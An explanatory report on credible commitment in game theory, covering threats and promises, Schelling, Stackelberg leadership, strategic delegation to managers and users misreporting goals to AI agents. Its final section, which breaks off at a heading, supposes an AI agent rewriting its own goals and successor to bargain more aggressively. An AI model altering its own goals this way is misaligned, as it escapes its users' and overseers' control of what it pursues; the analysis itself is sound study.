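# AI agents that bind their own future behaviour: credible commitment, bargaining and threats

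## Why giving up options can pay

In game theory and economics, a commitment is a step an agent takes now to remove or penalise some of its own later choices. A general who burns the bridges behind an army gives up the option of retreat. A borrower who pledges a house as security makes default expensive. Commitments can benefit the agent by changing what other parties expect it to do, and therefore how they act.

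A program that nobody can alter while it runs commits its owner to whatever actions are in its code. An AI agent that can change its own future policy, goals or successor could choose its own commitments, and committing in this way is called self-binding. Self-binding would let an agent make promises and threats that others would otherwise disbelieve. Whether self-binding between AI agents supports cooperation or enables extortion and deadlock depends on conditions that economists began studying in firms and governments long before such agents existed.

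### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff for each player at every possible outcome. A payoff is a number that measures how much the player wants the outcome, so it already includes any concern the player has for others. A policy is a complete rule for what a player will do in each situation it may face. Game theorists usually call this a strategy, but this report uses that word only in two standard terms. A pure strategy specifies actions without any randomness, while a mixed strategy chooses them at random, with probabilities that the player sets.

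A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, such that no player would gain by changing its own policy while the others kept theirs. An equilibrium need not be good for any player. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
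|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In the only equilibrium, both defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer the outcome where they cooperate and get 3 each.

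In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each must decide whether to swerve.

| Chicken | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drives on** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Here each driver's best action depends on what the other does. There are two pure-strategy equilibria, and in each one driver swerves while the other drives on. In a third equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability one half and has an expected payoff of 2. Each driver would like to be the one who drives on, but the payoffs alone do not determine which driver that will be.

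Commitment can settle who swerves. If A throws its steering wheel out of the window while B watches, B does best to swerve, and A gets 4. If both throw out their wheels, both get 0. An unconditional commitment like this doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If A binds itself to cooperate whatever B does, B will defect and A will get nothing. Binding itself to defect gains A nothing either, because B expected A to defect anyway. To benefit from commitment there, A needs a rule that makes its action depend on B's.

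### Credible promises and threats

When players move in turn, game theorists solve the game by backward induction. They work out what the last mover would do at each point it might reach, then what the mover before it would do knowing that, and so on back to the start. This rules out any plan that relies on a player later acting against its own interest. The economist Reinhard Selten used this reasoning to formalise the idea of a credible threat, according to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the 2005 economics award.

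A promise is a commitment to reward another party for complying, and a threat is a commitment to harm another party for refusing, even though carrying out either will leave its maker worse off. Either is credible if others have reason to expect its maker to carry it out. Because of this loss, the maker's words alone do not give others that reason.

The first case is a promise. A has 10 and can invest it with B, who turns it into 30. B can then return 15 or keep everything. Backward induction starts with B's choice. B prefers 30 to 15, so it would keep everything. A foresees this and keeps its 10, so B gets nothing. If B can bind itself in advance to return 15, A invests and both end with 15. B gains by giving up the option of keeping all 30, which was worthless because A would never have invested while B had it.

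Now suppose there is no investment to make. A has 10, and B demands 5 of it, threatening to destroy all 10 if A refuses. B would lose 2 by carrying out the threat. If B has not bound itself, it has no reason to carry out the threat once A has refused, so A can safely refuse. If B has bound itself to carry it out, A keeps 5 by giving in and nothing by refusing, so it gives in. But if A first binds itself to refuse every demand, B would lose 2 by carrying out a threat and gain nothing, so B does better not to make one.

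| Case | What happens | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, B free to keep everything | A does not invest | 10 | 0 |
| Investment, B has bound itself to return 15 | A invests and B returns 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Demand for 5, B free to do nothing | A refuses, B does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Demand for 5, B has bound itself to destroy | A pays | 5 | 5 |
| A has bound itself to refuse before B can commit | B makes no threat | 10 | 0 |

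B uses the same ability in both stories. Slantchev's international relations lecture *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment* (2005) defines credible commitment as the ability to make credible promises and threats. The promise raises the total from 10 to 30, but the threat leaves it at 10 and moves half of it from A to B. A ends up worse off than if B had been absent, which is characteristic of extortion. If A had refused after B bound itself to the threat, the total would have fallen to −2.

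If only B could commit, it might choose figures other than 15 and 5. Promising to return 11 would be enough to make A invest, and would leave B with 19. A would still pay if B demanded 9. So the power to commit also affects how the parties divide whatever is at stake, even when it creates the gain they are dividing.

B also gives up 15 every time its promise works, whereas it loses nothing from a threat that works beyond whatever it used to bind itself. It loses 2 only when A refuses. An agent that expects its victims to give in therefore has little reason, from its own payoffs, to hold back, and its restraint depends largely on how likely the other side is to resist.

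### Schelling's strategic moves

Thomas Schelling, the American economist who shared the 2005 Nobel prize, made this kind of manoeuvre a subject in its own right. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled getting the idea in graduate school from reviews of a book on game theory, then seeing it at work during five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations. In his words, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Economists studying bargaining had mostly asked what a fair outcome would be. The Nobel organisation's background paper on the award credits Schelling with examining instead the tactics bargainers use to tilt the outcome, including deliberately worsening their own options.

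*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) gives the example of a house worth $20,000 to one buyer and no more than $16,000 to anybody else. Any price between the two figures would suit both sides, and nothing in the situation determines which one they will agree on. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which the buyer forfeits $5,000 for paying more than $16,000. At $16,001 the buyer would now lose $1,001 overall. The bet works because it makes the buyer worse off at every price above $16,000. The seller can see that the buyer will refuse to pay more, so the buyer gets the $4,000 gain from the sale.

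Schelling called such a step a strategic move, meaning one that influences another party's choice in the mover's favour by changing what that party expects the mover to do. Some strategic moves fix an action, as discarding the steering wheel does. Promises and threats fix a response, and the mover has to bind itself before the other party acts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A needs to fix a response. Suppose that B moves first and A has bound itself to copy B's choice. B then gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates, and both get 3. Without the commitment, A would answer cooperation with defection and get 5, so B would foresee this and defect.

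Only half of A's rule needs a commitment, because A would answer defection with defection anyway. When A tells B this, it is giving what Schelling called a warning, a statement of what the speaker will have reason to do if the occasion arises. A threat is a statement of something the speaker would by then prefer not to do. The two can sound alike, so telling them apart requires looking at the speaker's payoffs after a refusal. In the earlier example, B would lose 2 by destroying A's 10, so B's announcement is a threat and needs backing. If B had stood to gain 1 from the destruction, perhaps because A was a competitor, the same words would have been a warning, and A would have had to believe them.

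That change creates a new difficulty for B. A will pay only if payment stops the harm, so every threat also includes a promise not to carry it out if A pays. A can easily believe that promise when destruction costs B 2. But if destruction gains B 1, B would still want to go ahead after taking the money, so A has no reason to pay unless B can bind itself to stop.

Schelling was as interested in promises as in threats, and he noticed that being unable to make a credible promise can hurt a party badly. A kidnapper may want to free a victim and hesitate only because the victim might talk. The victim would promise silence, but would have every reason to break that promise once free. Schelling suggested that the victim could give the kidnapper evidence of some shameful act, which the kidnapper could reveal if the victim talked. Similarly, he argued that being open to lawsuits helps a company borrow,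 because creditors can enforce its promise to repay.

A player can also commit through somebody else. Schelling described two ways to do this. The player can give a delegate instructions that the delegate cannot change, and let the other side see them, or it can choose a delegate with incentives of its own. An insurance company's threat to take a claim to court is more convincing than a private driver's, because the company has a reputation to protect in later cases. Extortionists who hire thugs to collect their money rely on the same principle, because a thug may be willing to do what the employer would shrink from. The Nobel Prize background paper adds the example of a firm's owners, who may profit by appointing a manager with limited powers to negotiate. In each case, the player has to choose the right delegate instead of finding the will to act itself, and an AI agent that designs its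 successor would be making such a choice.

### When only one side can commit

In 1934, the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg asked how much a firm gains if it can commit itself and its only competitor cannot. Game theorists still call the player that can commit the Stackelberg leader and the other the follower.

Suppose two firms sell the same good at a price of 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If they choose outputs at the same time, each produces 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If one firm can commit first to an output *q*, the follower's best reply is (12 − *q*)/2, and the leader earns *q*(12 − *q*)/2, which is largest at *q* = 6. The follower then produces 3, the price falls to 3, and the leader earns 18 while the follower earns 9. Once the follower has settled on 3, the leader would like to cut its output to 4.5 and earn 20.25. Its advantage depends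 on being unable to do so, because a follower that expected the cut would have produced more.

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) states that such results require a leader that cannot go back on its commitment and a follower that sees the commitment before it moves. The paper works through a small game in which the leader chooses Up or Down and the follower chooses Left or Right.

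| Leader's payoff first | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the leader and follower choose at the same time, Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower's best reply to Up is Left, so each gets 1. If the leader can commit to Down, the follower plays Right and the leader gets 2. Announcing Down without committing to it would achieve nothing, because the follower knows that the leader would always gain 1 by switching back to Up.

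The leader can do better still by committing to a lottery. If it commits to play Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51, the follower expects 0.51 from Right and 0.49 from Left. The follower therefore chooses Right, and the leader expects 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. By moving the probabilities closer to one half, the leader can get as close as it likes to 2.5. This requires the follower to see the probabilities but not the result of the draw before choosing. If the leader showed the follower the drawn action first, it would average at most 2.

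*On the value of commitment* (Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer, 2014) generalises comparisons like these by defining the value of pure commitment, the value of mixed commitment, and the ratio between the leader's best payoffs from mixed and pure commitment. It studies how large these can be in various classes of games, and how large they are on average when payoffs are drawn at random. In Conitzer's game, expressed as ratios of the leader's payoffs, they are 2, 2.5 and 1.25. The gain from commitment has no general upper limit. If the leader's payoffs of 2 and 3 are changed to 1,000 and 1,001, the leader still gets 1 in the simultaneous game but gets 1,000 by committing to Down.

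Committing to a pure strategy can also hurt the player who commits. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. A wins 1 from B if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability, and the average payoff is 0. If A commits to heads, B shows tails and A loses 1. If A instead commits to choosing with equal probability, its average payoff stays at 0.

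In general, a leader who can commit to a strategy can do at least as well as in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game, provided the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. If the leader commits to its strategy from that equilibrium, every action the follower might have played there is still a best reply. The follower then picks the best reply that suits the leader most, which gives the leader at least its equilibrium payoff. The assumption about ties is the weak point, because an indifferent follower has no reason to favour the leader.

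von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, dealt with the ties. They proved that in a finite two-player game the payoffs a leader can receive in equilibrium, when it can commit to mixed strategies, form an interval. As Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, restate the theorem, the bottom of this interval is at least as high as the leader's lowest Nash payoff, and the top at least as high as its highest. That compares two ranges, and it does not guarantee the leader more than every Nash payoff. Suppose that the follower can give the leader 5 or nothing and does not care which. The leader may then end up anywhere from 0 to 5, with commitment or without it.

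Such cases are rare. In a non-degenerate game, one in which no mixed strategy has more pure best replies than the number of actions it mixes, the interval shrinks to a single payoff, and

security level ≤ lowest Nash payoff ≤ highest Nash payoff ≤ leader's payoff,

where the security level is what a player can guarantee itself whatever the others do. Von Stengel and Zamir showed that the leader does at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium too, an equilibrium in which the players act on signals from a shared random device. The leader gets its way over ties by giving up a sliver of payoff, as Conitzer's leader does at 0.49.

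Leonardos and Melolidakis showed that in a non-degenerate game, if a leader's best commitment is a pure strategy, then that commitment and the follower's reply form a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. In Chicken, for example, a driver who commits to driving on secures their preferred equilibrium, and no other commitment would get them more. So when a leader can beat every Nash payoff by committing, its best commitment is always a lottery over actions.

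Lotteries of this kind are fragile. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that for almost all payoffs the leader has exactly one best commitment, which is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable. Unstable means that the follower has another best reply that leaves the leader worse off. In Conitzer's game the best commitment is the fair lottery, which leaves the follower indifferent, and if the follower happens to choose Left the leader gets 0.5 instead of 2.5. Lowering the probability from 0.5 to 0.49 removes the indifference, but a careless follower that picks Left still loses only 0.02, while the leader loses 2. At 0.4 the follower would lose 0.2 by picking Left, and the leader can expect 2.4 if it picks Right. A sensible leader facing an opponent that may err would probably accept that slightly lower payoff.

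With three or more players, most of these conclusions fail, as von Stengel and Zamir also noted. For example, A guards one of two rooms, and two raiders succeed, at a loss of 1 to A, only if both enter the unguarded room. When all three choose at the same time, A loses no more than a quarter on average in any equilibrium, because the raiders cannot both settle on one room without A guarding it. If A instead commits publicly to a fair lottery between the rooms, A can no longer respond to the raiders' choice, so both can head for the same room and succeed half the time. No other lottery protects A better against raiders who coordinate.

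None of these theorems rules out a loss for the follower. In the market with two firms, the leader gains 2 and the follower loses 7. In Conitzer's game, the follower gets 1 both without commitment and when the leader commits to Down, but only about 0.5 when the leader commits to its best lottery. In the Traveler's Dilemma, by contrast, both players gain a lot from commitment. Each names a whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number, plus 2 for whoever named it and minus 2 for the other. If the numbers are equal, each receives that number. Each player wants to undercut the other by one, so the only equilibrium has both naming 2. If one player commits to 100, the other does best to name 99, and the leader receives 97 and the follower 101. Leonardos and Melolidakis calculated the leader's best commitment and found that it gives both players the same amount, close to the most they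 could jointly achieve.

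## Owners who give their managers goals other than profit

Stackelberg's leader earns more than its competitor by committing to an output first, but few firms can show that they are unable to change an output they have announced. In the 1980s, economists found that a firm's owner can gain the same advantage through how it pays its manager. John Vickers published a version of the idea in 1985. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, and Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, then worked it out for firms that choose quantities and firms that choose prices. An owner who wants only profit may do best with a manager who wants something else, because competitors respond to what the manager will do. Economists call this strategic delegation, which means appointing an agent with different goals from one's own to change how rivals behave.

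The usual theory of managers' pay assumes that a manager may shirk or take personal benefits, so owners look for the pay plan that best steers the manager towards profit. In *Compensation Disclosures and Strategic Commitment* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021), Matthew Bloomfield, an accounting researcher at the Wharton School, called this the dominant view but argued that it does not explain all the pay plans that firms use. Strategic delegation gives owners a reason to reward something other than profit even if the manager is perfectly diligent.

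### Pay as a commitment

The model has two stages. First, each firm's owner publicly chooses a pay scheme. Then the managers, who can see both schemes, choose their outputs or prices at the same time. Each manager maximises

αΠ + (1 − α)S,

where Π is the firm's profit, S is its sales revenue, and α is a weight that the owner chooses. A manager with α = 1 cares only about profit. A value below 1 rewards sales as well, and a value above 1 penalises them. The owners care only about profit, and the manager's wage does not affect their choice, because they adjust the fixed part of the salary until the job is just worth taking.

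If a firm sells *q* units at price *p* and each unit costs *c* to make, its profit is (*p* − *c*)*q* and its revenue is *pq*. The manager therefore maximises

α(*p* − *c*)*q* + (1 − α)*pq* = (*p* − α*c*)*q*.

This is the profit of a firm whose unit cost is α*c*. If the true cost is 40 and α is 0.7, the manager acts exactly like a profit-maximiser who believes the cost is 28. Extra units look cheaper to this manager, who therefore wants to sell more whatever the rival does. A lower α thus shifts the manager's reaction function, which gives the manager's best choice for each choice the rival might make.

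### When firms choose quantities

Suppose two firms sell the same good at a price of 100 − *Q*, where *Q* is their total output, and each unit costs 40. Economists call this kind of market, in which firms choose quantities, Cournot competition. Manager 1's best output is (100 − 40α₁ − *q*₂)/2, and manager 2's has the same form. Solving the two equations together gives

*q*₁ = (100 − 80α₁ + 40α₂)/3.

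If both owners reward only profit, each firm produces 20, the price is 60, and each earns 20 × 20 = 400. If only owner 1 sets α at 0.7, manager 1 produces 28, manager 2 cuts back to 16, and the price falls to 56. Owner 1 earns 16 × 28 = 448 and owner 2 earns 16 × 16 = 256. If both owners choose 0.7, each firm produces 24, the price is 52, and each earns 12 × 24 = 288.

| Owner 1's profit first | Owner 2 sets α = 1 | Owner 2 sets α = 0.7 |
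|---|---|---|
| **Owner 1 sets α = 1** | 400, 400 | 256, 448 |
| **Owner 1 sets α = 0.7** | 448, 256 | 288, 288 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each owner does better by choosing 0.7 whatever the other does, and both end up with 288 instead of 400.

The owners would reach the same result if they could choose any value of α. Owner 1's best reply is α₁ = 0.875 − 0.25α₂, and owner 2's is the same with the subscripts swapped, so the only equilibrium has both at 0.7. If owner 2 rewards only profit, owner 1's best choice is 0.625. Manager 1 then produces 30 and manager 2 produces 15, as they would if firm 1 were a Stackelberg leader, and the owners earn 450 and 225. A lower α would reduce firm 1's profit, which would be only 311 if owner 1 paid its manager entirely on sales (α = 0).

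Like Stackelberg's leader, an owner who sets α at 0.7 must be unable to go back on that choice, because once manager 2 has settled on an output of 16, owner 1 would earn 484 from an output of 22.

Both owners could earn more if they had their managers produce less. If both set α at 1.375, each firm would produce 15 and earn 450. But either owner could then earn about 703 by lowering α to 0.53, which would leave the other with about 70. Neither owner's commitment depends on what the other does, so their commitments can't resolve the dilemma.

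Customers benefit because the price falls from 60 to 52. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would be willing to pay and what they do pay, rises from 800 to 1,152. This gain of 352 exceeds the owners' combined loss of 224.

### When firms choose prices

In the second market, the two firms sell different but competing products and choose prices, which economists call Bertrand competition. Each firm sells 100 minus its own price plus half its rival's price, and each unit again costs 40. Manager 1's best price is 50 + 20α₁ + *p*₂/4. If both owners reward only profit, each firm charges about 93.3, sells 53.3 units and earns about 2,844.

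Rewarding sales would backfire here, because a manager who wanted more sales would cut the price and the rival would cut its price in reply. So the owners set α above 1, which makes a manager less eager to sell. In equilibrium, α is about 1.18, and each manager acts as though a unit cost 47.3. The price rises to about 98.2, each firm sells 50.9 units, and each owner earns about 2,962.

| Owner 1's profit first | Owner 2 sets α = 1 | Owner 2 sets α = 1.18 |
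|---|---|---|
| **Owner 1 sets α = 1** | 2,844, 2,844 | 2,949, 2,857 |
| **Owner 1 sets α = 1.18** | 2,857, 2,949 | 2,962, 2,962 |

Each owner again does better by changing its manager's goals, whatever the other does, but this time both benefit. If only one owner does so, it gains just 13, while its competitor gains 104. The owners still earn less than they could by colluding on a price of 120, which would give them 3,200 each.

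The higher price reduces consumer surplus by about 505, more than twice the two owners' combined gain. As Sklivas summarised it, delegation moves quantity competition towards perfect competition and price competition towards collusion.

### Strategic substitutes and complements

The two markets differ in how a manager responds to the rival. Actions are strategic substitutes if a player's best reply to an increase in the rival's action is to reduce its own, and strategic complements if the best reply is to increase its own. *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes* (Potters and Yang, 2019) states the test using the cross-derivative of a player's payoff, which measures how an increase in the rival's action changes the player's gain from increasing its own. This derivative is −1 in the quantity market above, so outputs are substitutes, and 0.5 in the price market, so prices are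 complements.

An owner can use this to choose the manager's goals. In the quantity market, the owner wants the rival to produce less, which it will do if it expects the owner's firm to produce a lot. An aggressive manager creates that expectation. In the price market, the owner wants the rival to charge more, which it will do if it expects the owner's firm to set a high price, so the owner needs a gentler manager. Although the owners have the same motive in both markets, delegation leaves them worse off in the quantity market and better off in the price market.

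That difference in outcome depends partly on which goals the owners can choose. In Miller and Pazgal's (2001) *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, each owner tells its manager to maximise the firm's own profit plus some multiple of the rival's profit. Miller and Pazgal proved that, with linear demand and constant unit costs, prices and outputs are the same whether both firms choose prices, both choose quantities, or one chooses a price and the other a quantity.

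Their formulas apply to the two competing products above. Without delegation, price-setting firms charge 93.3 and earn 2,844 each, while quantity-setting firms end up with a price of 104 and earn 3,072 each. With delegation, the price is 100 and each firm earns 3,000 in either case, so delegation still helps price-setting firms and hurts quantity-setting firms. Owners of price-setting firms still choose kindness, making their managers give the rival's profit a third of the weight they give their own firm's. Owners of quantity-setting firms still choose spite, making their managers willing to give up a fifth of a unit of profit to reduce the rival's profit by one unit.

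### How much depends on the assumptions

Owners could use contracts other than a reward for profit and sales. Suppose each owner instead ordered its manager to produce a fixed amount. If both did so at the same time, the managers could not respond to each other, and the owners would be back in the original game, where each orders 20 units and earns 400. An aggressive manager is valuable only if the rival's manager will produce less in response, so the dilemma arises because contracts that reward profit and sales leave both managers free to respond.

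*Strategic incentives for market share* (Ritz, 2005) found a less extreme version of this effect. When outputs are strategic substitutes, an owner does better by rewarding market share than by rewarding sales. Rewarding market share makes the manager aggressive, but it also makes the manager's output respond less to the rival's, so the rival's owner has less to gain from aggression. In the quantity market above, each owner would earn about 315 under market-share contracts, compared with 288 under sales contracts and 400 under pure profit contracts.

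Contracts that reward the manager for cooperating when the rival cooperates could do even better, because one firm's restraint would then depend on the other's.

Fershtman and Judd found that owners depart less from pure profit incentives when they are unsure of future costs, though this effect is weaker when the two firms' costs tend to move together. Suppose that the unit cost in the quantity market will be 20 or 60 with equal probability, and that the managers learn it only after the owners have fixed α. The equilibrium α rises from 0.7 to 0.8 if both firms always have the same cost, and to about 0.83 if their costs are independent. This happens because managers act as if the cost were α times its true value, so an α of 0.7 lowers the perceived cost by 18 when the true cost is 60 but by only 6 when it is 20. The owners would prefer the larger reduction when costs are low, since each extra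 sale is then worth more.

Uncertainty about demand has no such effect in this market. If the price will be either 80 − *Q* or 120 − *Q* with equal probability, and the managers learn which before choosing their outputs, the owners still choose α = 0.7. The owners would like to lower the perceived cost by 8 when demand is weak and by 16 when it is strong. Setting α = 0.7 lowers it by 12, the average of the two.

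The worked examples also assume that the firms are alike. In Buchen, Hartmann and Palermo's *Our product is unique* (2021), two firms choose quantities and one makes a better product. The owners hire managers who underestimate how easily customers would switch between the products and so compete more aggressively. If the products are close enough substitutes and the difference in quality is large enough, the firm with the better product earns more than it would if neither owner delegated. Suppose buyers would pay up to 10 per cent more for the better product, and an extra unit of either product lowers the other's price 90 per cent as much as its own. By the paper's formulas, delegation then raises that firm's profit by about 5 per cent and cuts its rival's by a third. That firm would have no reason to support a ban on such delegation, although two equal firms would both want one.

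Finally, the rival's manager must know the contract. A secret contract generally does not influence the rival, since the rival cannot respond to terms it has not seen.

### Do owners really do this?

In *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, Huck, Müller and Normann (2004) tested the quantity model on 72 students at Humboldt University in Berlin. Half played owners and half played managers, over 15 simulated years. Each year, the owners chose between a contract based on profit and one that added a bonus for sales. Both managers saw the choices, then each picked an output of 16, 20, 24 or 28. The experimenters set the price at 60 minus total output, with no production costs, and the bonus at 12 per unit. The market is the same as the quantity market above, with the cost of 40 already subtracted from the price, and the bonus has the same effect as α = 0.7.

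Huck, Müller and Normann (2000), in an earlier working paper with the same title, printed the payoff table that the owners saw. It contains the profits calculated above, rounded. Each owner earns 400 if both choose profit contracts and 290 if both choose bonuses. If only one chooses the bonus, that owner earns 450 and the other earns 260. The theory therefore predicts that every owner will choose the bonus, but owners chose it in only 16 to 27 per cent of cases across three versions of the experiment. In the version where the firms met a new rival each year and the managers set outputs four times a year, no owner chose it in the last five years.

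The managers' behaviour explains most of this. When only one manager had a bonus, the other should have cut output to 16 units. In the markets where the same two firms met throughout, the manager without a bonus produced 23 on average, and the manager with one produced about 24 rather than the predicted 28. An owner who alone offered a bonus earned 293 points on average, far below the predicted 450. Two owners who both stuck to profit earned roughly 420 each, judging by their firms' average output. Huck and colleagues suggested that disadvantaged managers were willing to lose money to avoid falling behind. Given how the managers behaved, owners who avoided the bonus were simply maximising their own income, though they may have looked cooperative.

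Potters and Yang later tested both kinds of market with 180 participants and gave the principals, who played the owners, a much wider choice. Each principal set a weight λ between 0 and 2 on its own payoff, and its agent then maximised λ times that payoff plus 1 − λ times the other principal's. A weight above 1 therefore gave the agent a reason to lower the other principal's payoff.

| | Predicted λ | Average λ chosen | Principal's payoff without delegation (predicted) | With delegation (predicted) | With delegation (observed) |
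|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic substitutes | 1.4 | 1.38 | 73.5 | 67.2 | 64.5 |
| Strategic complements | 0.6 | 1.19 | 44.4 | 67.2 | 44.6 |

With substitutes, the principals behaved almost exactly as predicted and were worse off as a result. With complements, they were predicted to choose generous agents and gain a lot, but on average they chose slightly hostile ones and gained almost nothing. Their agents were already more cooperative than their pay gave them reason to be. Given this behaviour, Potters and Yang calculated that the best weight was about 1.10, not 0.6.

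Experiments support the harmful half of the theory better than the helpful half, although Huck and colleagues found that retaliation can prevent even the harmful effect. Both studies suggest that the owners respond sensibly to their situation and that the theory mispredicts how the people they hire behave. A software agent that only maximised the goal its user gave it would not resent an unequal outcome. It might therefore fit the model better than a student does, and it would also resist an aggressive rival less.

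Evidence from real firms supports the same conclusion for quantity competition. *Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment* (Bloomfield, 2021) examined the effects of a 2006 change in US rules that forced listed companies to publish more detail about executives' pay. Large Cournot firms responded by adding revenue-based pay for their chief executives, and their markets became more aggressive, with higher spending on production and lower margins. The timing fits the theory, in which such pay is useful only once rivals can see it. Potters and Yang reported that an earlier version of the study found no such effect in Bertrand industries, but lacked reliable data to test whether pay in those industries encourages collusion.

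Ritz noted that General Motors and Ford, in their 2004 statements to shareholders, listed market share among the factors that determined executives' bonuses. The banks Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch did much the same. In June 2005, General Motors was giving buyers average discounts of $7,032 per vehicle while carmakers' profits were thin. Ritz called this evidence suggestive but selective, and a company may reward market share for other reasons.

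### Users who instruct their AI agents

A user who sends an AI agent into a market is in much the same position as the owner of a firm. The user decides what goals to report to the agent, which then competes with other users' agents. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) asked whether users should report their goals truthfully. They studied agents that play a game repeatedly and minimise regret, which means that over time the agents do about as well, on average, as they would have by sticking to the best single action throughout. The users also play a game with one another by choosing what to report to their agents. The researchers found that users often gain by misreporting.

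For example, suppose that both owners in the quantity market replace their managers with learning agents, which settle on the equilibrium for the costs the owners report. If one owner's true cost is 40 but it reports 28, its agent will produce 28 units, the rival's agent will learn to produce 16, and the owner will earn 448 instead of 400. The lie has the same effect as setting α = 0.7, and if both owners tell it, they earn 288 each.

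The owner of a firm had to publish the manager's contract, but this user doesn't have to announce anything, because the rival's agent adapts to the outputs it meets in the market whether or not anyone knows the reason for them. The user does need the patience to leave their own agent's instructions unchanged while the rival's agent learns.

In separate work on auctions, Kolumbus and Nisan found that using learning agents to bid can reverse the textbook advice on when to be truthful. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and a person bidding directly can do no better than to bid what the item is worth to them. In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so a person should bid less than the item is worth to them. When learning agents bid for them, users can gain by misreporting their values to the agents in a second-price auction, but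 do best to report them truthfully in a first-price auction.

In a second-price auction, an agent that keeps losing earns nothing from any of its bids, so it has no reason to settle on the highest of them. Its bids stay spread out below its reported value, and the winner pays less than that value on average. A user with a lower value can exploit this by exaggerating that value enough for their agent to win. In a first-price auction, the winning agent learns to bid just enough to beat the loser's reported value, so its user pays roughly what they would have paid in a second-price auction with truthful bids.

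*When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) places this reversal in a more general theory and derives a formula for how much a user can gain by misreporting to a given agent. It also notes that some designs for AI markets assume that users communicate truthfully with their agents. If they don't, the outcomes in such a market may reflect preferences that nobody holds.

These results concern agents that learn by well-understood rules. Language models may negotiate less predictably, and may also negotiate badly. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of models bargaining over supply contracts, compares their play with equilibrium play to detect agents that waste value through delay or accept deals worse than no deal. It also cites Imas and colleagues (2025), who found that results still vary considerably with the person who delegates. If an agent misunderstands its instructions or carries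 them out badly, a carefully chosen false goal could easily do its user more harm than good.

Delegation can also change how people behave. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of behavioural experiments, reports that people bargain more fairly when they act through a programmed agent. It suggests that programming an agent in advance works as a commitment, because people cannot react in anger to what others do during the game. But the review also cites evidence that delegation can make people more selfish and more willing to cheat. Removing anger also has a drawback in markets like the one in Berlin, where the managers' readiness to retaliate kept the owners out of their dilemma.

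### Adding a delegate that nobody uses

Most users will choose an agent from those on offer instead of designing one, so the list of available agents also matters. In *The Poisoned Apple Effect*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) studied what happens when someone adds an agent to that list. They used a dataset of more than 580,000 decisions by 13 language models in games of bargaining, trade and persuasion. In their setup, a regulator first chooses the rules of the market, such as whether the agents may exchange messages. Two users, Alice and Bob, then each choose a language model to represent them, and the payoffs for each pairing come from the dataset.

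In the main example, Alice and Bob are bargaining over how to split a sum, and the regulator wants the result to be as equal as possible. With four models available, the regulator chooses a set of rules called Market 4, under which Alice gets 0.49 and Bob gets 0.50. Alice then releases a fifth model, which Bob can also use. If the regulator kept Market 4, Alice would choose the new model, and the fairness score would fall from 1.00 to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to Market 8, where the score is 0.990. Neither user chooses the new model there, but Alice now gets 0.52 and Bob only 0.46.

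In Schelling's terms, the new model works as a warning, although Shapira and colleagues describe it as a threat. Alice would want to use it under the old rules, so the regulator has every reason to believe that Alice would. The manoeuvre is unusual because Alice gains by adding an option, whereas most commitments work by removing one. The release is a commitment only in that Alice can't withdraw the model once it is public.

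The researchers simulated more than 50,000 such situations and repeatedly found that a new model helped one user and hurt the other. In about a third of those cases, neither user chose the new model. New models often improved the outcome when the regulator was trying to maximise the total payoff, but frequently worsened it when the regulator was aiming for fairness.

The example assumes a regulator that changes the whole market over a difference of 0.014 in its fairness score and does not consider how its choice will affect later releases. A real regulator would probably be slower and less exact. But ignoring new models is also risky, since in about 40 per cent of the simulations the regulator's measure got worse if it left the rules unchanged. A regulator could try committing in advance to keep Market 4 whatever anyone released. That would deter Alice only if using the new model under the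 old rules earned no more than the 0.49 Alice was already getting.

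## Agents that rewrite their own goals

An agent that can edit its own goals can get the effect of hiring an aggressive manager without relying on anyone else, because its present self can act as the owner and its later self as the manager. Suppose such an agent runs a firm in the quantity market and cares only about profit. If it gives its later self a taste for sales corresponding to α = 0.7, it will earn 448 instead of 400, provided that its rival sees the change and hasn't made a similar one.

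In some ways a later self is a better delegate than a hired manager. It needs no wage, can't refuse the job, and works wholeheartedly for whatever goals it receives. A firm's owner still wants profit after hiring a manager, and would like to overrule the manager once the rival has cut its output. An agent that has rewritten its goals no longer holds the old ones, so it doesn't want to go back to them. But unlike a manager, who can't rewrite the pay contract, a later self can rewrite itself again, perhaps in a way the first self would have hated.

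### Why an agent would normally protect its goals

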